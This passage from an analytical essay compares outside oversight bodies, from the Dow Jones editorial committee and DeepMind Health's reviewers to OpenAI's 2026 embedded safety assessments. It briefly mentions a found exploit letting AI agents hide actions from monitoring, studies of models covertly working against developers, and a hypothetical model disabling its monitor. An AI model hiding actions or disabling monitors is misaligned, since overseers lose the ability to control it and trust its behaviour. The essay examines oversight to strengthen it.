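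The family had first asked for much more, according to the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR). Dow Jones would have remained a separate entity inside News Corp with a 12-member board. Two family nominees and three independent journalism experts would have had the sole right to hire and fire the top editors. The plan would also have guaranteed the jobs of four named people, including Marcus Brauchli, the new managing editor.

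The Bancrofts settled for a five-member committee outside the board. It could approve or reject the appointment and removal of the managing editor of Dow Jones Newswires, the company's news agency, and of the Journal's most senior news and opinion editors, but it could not choose anyone itself. According to Article & Journal Resources' *Meet the Editorial Committee* (2007), the editors had the sole power to hire and fire their staff and to make news decisions, and they could appeal to the committee in a dispute. News Corp set their budgets, which limited their hiring, as Roush (2007) also noted in *WSJ posts editorial agreement between Dow Jones and News Corp*.

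The contract that News Corporation drew up made the committee a party, so the committee could sue to enforce its decisions without relying on the family or a state official. This gave it a stronger legal position than most of the monitors in the earlier cases had.

Under the proposal, News Corp and Dow Jones would choose the members by mutual agreement, and none could have a connection to either company, according to Newswatch's *WSJ execs give cautious support to editorial deal* (2007). The first five, listed in World Screen's *Bancrofts Agree to Support News Corp. Bid*, were Louis Boccardi, a former head of the Associated Press; Thomas Bray, a former newspaper editor; Jennifer Dunn, a former Republican member of Congress; Jack Fuller, a former editor and publisher of the Chicago Tribune; and Nicholas Negroponte, who co-founded the MIT Media Lab. News Corp reportedly paid each member $100,000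 a year. It had also backed Negroponte's One Laptop per Child project, which might have disqualified him under a strict reading of the independence rule.

International Business Times' *Dow Jones pact gives group power to OK editors* reported that the committee resembled one Murdoch's News Corp had set up when it bought The Times of London. Harold Evans, a former editor of that paper, said the earlier arrangement had failed to keep Murdoch out of editorial affairs.

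The sale closed in December 2007, and Brauchli resigned in April 2008. The committee had a right to approve his removal, but News Corp had not told it beforehand that he was leaving. The committee complained that News Corp had violated the letter and spirit of the agreement, and CJR's *WSJ's Committee of the Absurd* (2008) agreed. Another CJR article pointed out that the contract did not expressly cover an editor who resigned in return for money after losing much of his authority. The appeals procedure was also of little use, because an editor who has accepted a settlement has no reason to appeal.

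CJR's *The WSJ's Little Committee That Failed…* (2008) compared the committee's members to clay dolls with worried faces. A week later, CJR's *WSJ committee Must Prove Its Mettle* (2008) gave them the benefit of the doubt and told them to fight. They did not sue, and a lawsuit would have been awkward because no court was likely to send Brauchli back to a job he had agreed to leave. The committee's best leverage was its power to reject his successor, but in May it approved News Corp's choice, Robert Thomson, who had edited Murdoch's Times.

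The committee did win some changes to the agreement. News Corp agreed that the protection would cover whoever made the main news and editorial decisions, whatever their title. It also had to give timely notice of potential changes and get the committee's approval before taking steps that might lead to an editor's removal, according to Talking Biz News. These terms might have helped Brauchli if they had been in place a few months earlier.

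News Corp could not abolish the committee because it had signed a contract. The committee still exists, and its members have included Paul Ingrassia, a former managing editor of Reuters, whom the Dow Jones Special Committee (2016) added after Fuller died. Bray and Boccardi, two of the original five members, were still its chair and secretary when John Tefft, a former American ambassador, joined, according to a later notice in Talking Biz News. But News Corp got the managing editor it wanted within months of the sale by making the protected job less attractive and then paying its holder to leave. An AI company could do the same with a safety chief, even if an outside monitor could veto that person's dismissal.

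### DeepMind Health's unpaid reviewers

DeepMind, a London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, set up a health division that worked with British hospitals. Its main product, Streams, was an app that warned doctors when a patient might have acute kidney injury. To build and test it, DeepMind received records on about 1.6 million patients from the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals. Press reports in 2016 revealed how much data the hospitals had shared, often without the patients' knowledge.

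In July 2016 DeepMind Health named nine independent reviewers. Julian Huppert, a scientist and former Liberal Democrat member of parliament, chaired the group, which included Richard Horton, the editor of the medical journal The Lancet. The company did not pay the reviewers, but it gave them a budget to commission outside experts, let them question its staff, and agreed that they would publish an annual report. No law or contract with the hospitals required any of this.

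The first report, in July 2017, criticised the original data agreement with the Royal Free as unclear and said DeepMind had done too little to involve patients and the public. That month Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner, ruled that the Royal Free had broken the law by sharing the records, and the Royal Free signed an undertaking to change its practices. The reviewers started work too late to stop the transfer, but they were free to criticise the company that had invited them, even when it was embarrassing for the company.

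In their second report, in June 2018, the reviewers asked how far DeepMind Health could resist if Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind, told it to break a promise, and how much a new chief executive could undo. The reviewers themselves had no power to prevent Alphabet or a new chief executive from doing these things.

In November 2018, DeepMind announced that its Streams team would move to Google. It had earlier assured the public that it would never link patients' data to Google accounts. The company said its independent review panel had been designed for a British organisation and would not suit a global one. Patients kept some protection, because the hospitals still controlled the data under their contracts and Google needed new agreements with them. But the panel's work ended just as Google, a larger company, became responsible for keeping DeepMind's promises.

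Google may have been right that a nine-person British panel was the wrong body to supervise a worldwide health business, but it could have kept the panel running until it had a replacement. The reviewers were unpaid, which removed one reason to be lenient, but they had no contract like the one that protected the Dow Jones committee, so nobody could require Google to keep them.

### OpenAI's advisory commission

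In April 2025 OpenAI named a commission to advise its charity, which was then due to lose control of the business. The members included the labour leader Dolores Huerta; Monica Lozano, a foundation president who sat on Apple's board; Robert Ross, formerly of The California Endowment; and Jack Oliver, a lawyer. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI taps high-profile advisors for its nonprofit*, noted that the announcement came a week after dozens of Californian charities had petitioned the attorney general to stop the restructuring, and suspected that the commission was partly meant to win public support.

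The commission was temporary and its advice was not binding, according to *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, an Associated Press report published by WTOP. The commission recommended that OpenAI give the charity far more resources and consult communities about how AI was affecting them. The charity had become very small. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, after the business moved out of the charity, and it gave away only $7.6 million in 2024.

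OpenAI seems to have followed much of the advice. The charity announced $40.5 million in community grants in December 2025, before its much larger pledge the following March. The advice may have encouraged this, though two attorneys general were also watching the charity by then. The commission had no power over the board and no authority to examine how the directors ran the company or whether they put the mission first. The commission's job ended once it had given its advice, so OpenAI did not need to reshape it or end it early.

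### How OpenAI came to admit assessors

Outside researchers have tested AI models for years, mostly through the same kind of interface customers use. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI supplied a version without its usual safeguards and let METR read the model's raw reasoning. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what it published (METR 2026).

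In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. OpenAI had them escorted on site and gave them devices that stayed there. The researchers found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The researchers could not disclose what OpenAI had removed, and had not verified its claim to have fixed the flaws in its live safeguards.

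This work was useful, and it is good evidence that outsiders working inside a company can find problems its staff have missed. But a reader of the summary could not tell how serious the remaining problems were.

After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic promised to admit independent evaluators, and in September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access". That month, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended that assessors work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and have a clear way to escalate concerns. They would examine how the company monitors AI agents working inside it, the limits on what those agents may do, and whether the models are aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals their developers intend. A day later OpenAI published its own principles, which included time for a company to fix problems before assessors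 publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, the day California sued the company. The table is based on what OpenAI and the assessors have said about the work.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone could detect it | Six people for four months |
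| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | A second assessment, of monitoring, still needs agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | Six weeks from early December, without pay |

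### The terms of the assessments

OpenAI agrees the scope with each assessor. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying, but OpenAI acknowledged that this was narrower than the survey METR had proposed in October. METR had also asked to analyse incidents inside the company. OpenAI limits Apollo's access to agreed claims, models and periods. It may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons but has promised not to hide anything just because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. That promise is valuable but hard to check, since Apollo won't usually know what it has not seen.

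Transluce can request more access during the assessment, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, which is a sensible partial check on OpenAI's control over access. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the clearest account of any of the four agreements, and it states that the access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

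The assessors work at OpenAI, in a secure environment. OpenAI gives Transluce's staff devices and a workspace, and must approve each person before the work starts. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable, because AI companies worry that assessors could carry secrets to rivals. Time on site has been a problem in the past. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI in total and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than a human's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Four months for Apollo's team is a large improvement. (Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the terms it criticises also appear in the assessors' own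 announcements.)

OpenAI has more control over interviews. It chooses the employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI says that it expects to deepen these relationships and that no standards for this kind of work exist yet.

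Apollo also cannot publish anything based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule protects against gossip and honest mistakes, since an engineer may well be wrong in casual conversation about a system that another team built. But employees who know that the company will review their remarks have a reason to say less. Trustees in Hawaii got a similar effect by insisting on knowing whom the court's master interviewed.

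OpenAI had also recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation. The stated reason concerned how they had shared information with outside collaborators, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He thought the dismissals might make other employees more cautious with the assessors. All three researchers described the new programme as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, has an obvious grievance but gave a first-hand account of outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access in the week he left.

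Transluce takes a dispute about access or redactions first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. It can also go to the committee directly. This direct route is the best feature of the arrangement, even though most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

OpenAI's protocols address conflicts of interest through disclosure and cooling-off periods. Transluce and its staff accept no payment, and OpenAI covers computing costs. Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. Mowshowitz took the refusal as a good sign about Goodfire's motives but thought its role looked like contract work for OpenAI. Goodfire may well make the models safer, but a supplier that reports mainly to its client does a different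 job from an independent monitor. Apollo and METR have both worked with OpenAI before, and any assessor that hopes to be invited back has some reason to soften its criticism.

The publication terms are better than those of the summer. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an evaluator's right to describe the limits of its own work essential. Transluce has editorial control of its report but cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. These are often a company's newest and most capable systems, so the public may learn least about the most important models. The Safety and Security Committee will receive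 Transluce's complete findings.

The assessors may see more of OpenAI's technical records than California's attorney general says he got with subpoenas. Transluce's staff, for example, will read models' raw reasoning and a large number of transcripts from past training and tests. A company is more willing to share records with people it has chosen, under terms it has negotiated, but it can also stop more easily. These assessments are pilots, so OpenAI could end the arrangement by not agreeing to another round. OpenAI and Transluce intend a longer assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that the limits on access might prevent Apollo from reaching a firm conclusion. This could be a new complaint or a restatement of the terms Apollo disclosed in November.

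### The White House accord and California's law

OpenAI said the assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported at the time. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. A signatory that dropped its auditor would face criticism and perhaps the president's displeasure. The board committee would consist of directors, so it would add expertise and attention but not independence from the board.

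California legislators removed a requirement for independent audits from the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act before passing it in 2025. The act still requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million if a company breaks its own framework. A company may change the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If OpenAI wrote embedded assessments into its framework, it could still end them, but it would have to explain why publicly, a protection that DeepMind Health's reviewers did not have.

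### A safe model and a loyal board

A safety assessor examines what a model does and whether the company's safeguards would catch it misbehaving. The evidence is technical, and another team can often repeat the experiments. A fiduciary monitor uses minutes, contracts and financial disclosures to examine whether the directors informed themselves, whether any of them had a personal interest, and whether they acted for the mission.

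Directors can do their duty and still approve a dangerous model. The Safety and Security Committee could study all the available evidence, ignore commercial pressure, and approve a model with a dangerous flaw that no existing test would reveal. Directors could also breach their duty while the company releases a safe model, for example by steering a large contract to a business they partly owned. Testing the model would not uncover that, and the four assessors have no role in questions like the one about OpenAI's Cerebras contract.

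Much of OpenAI's mission is also unrelated to whether a model behaves well. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that people tend to look at whether the wealth OpenAI creates serves charity, but that it is equally important to ask whether the product itself serves humanity as its founders intended. An assessor could establish that ChatGPT does not deceive its users and still not know who benefits from it.

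The 2025 agreement lets directors consider only the mission when they make a safety decision, so what they knew at the time bears on their loyalty as well as on safety. Suppose an assessor tells the committee that a monitoring system misses most attempts by a model to disable it. The company releases the model the next week, and the minutes record a long discussion of a funding round. The assessor's report would prove that the directors had been warned, and the minutes would suggest why they went ahead. Neither would be enough alone to show disloyalty, because directors may reasonably disagree with an assessor, and discussing money doesn't necessarily mean they based the safety decision on it.

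At present, nobody outside OpenAI can compare the assessors' full findings with the board's records. The assessors have no announced access to board minutes, and the attorneys general have no automatic right to the assessors' full reports. Mowshowitz observed that none of the four assessments tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the part of a safety assessor's job closest to fiduciary monitoring. California could request the full reports under OpenAI's promise of "timely information", or try to subpoena them. It could also ask when the committee received Transluce's complete findings and what it did about them, a question that requires no technical expertise.
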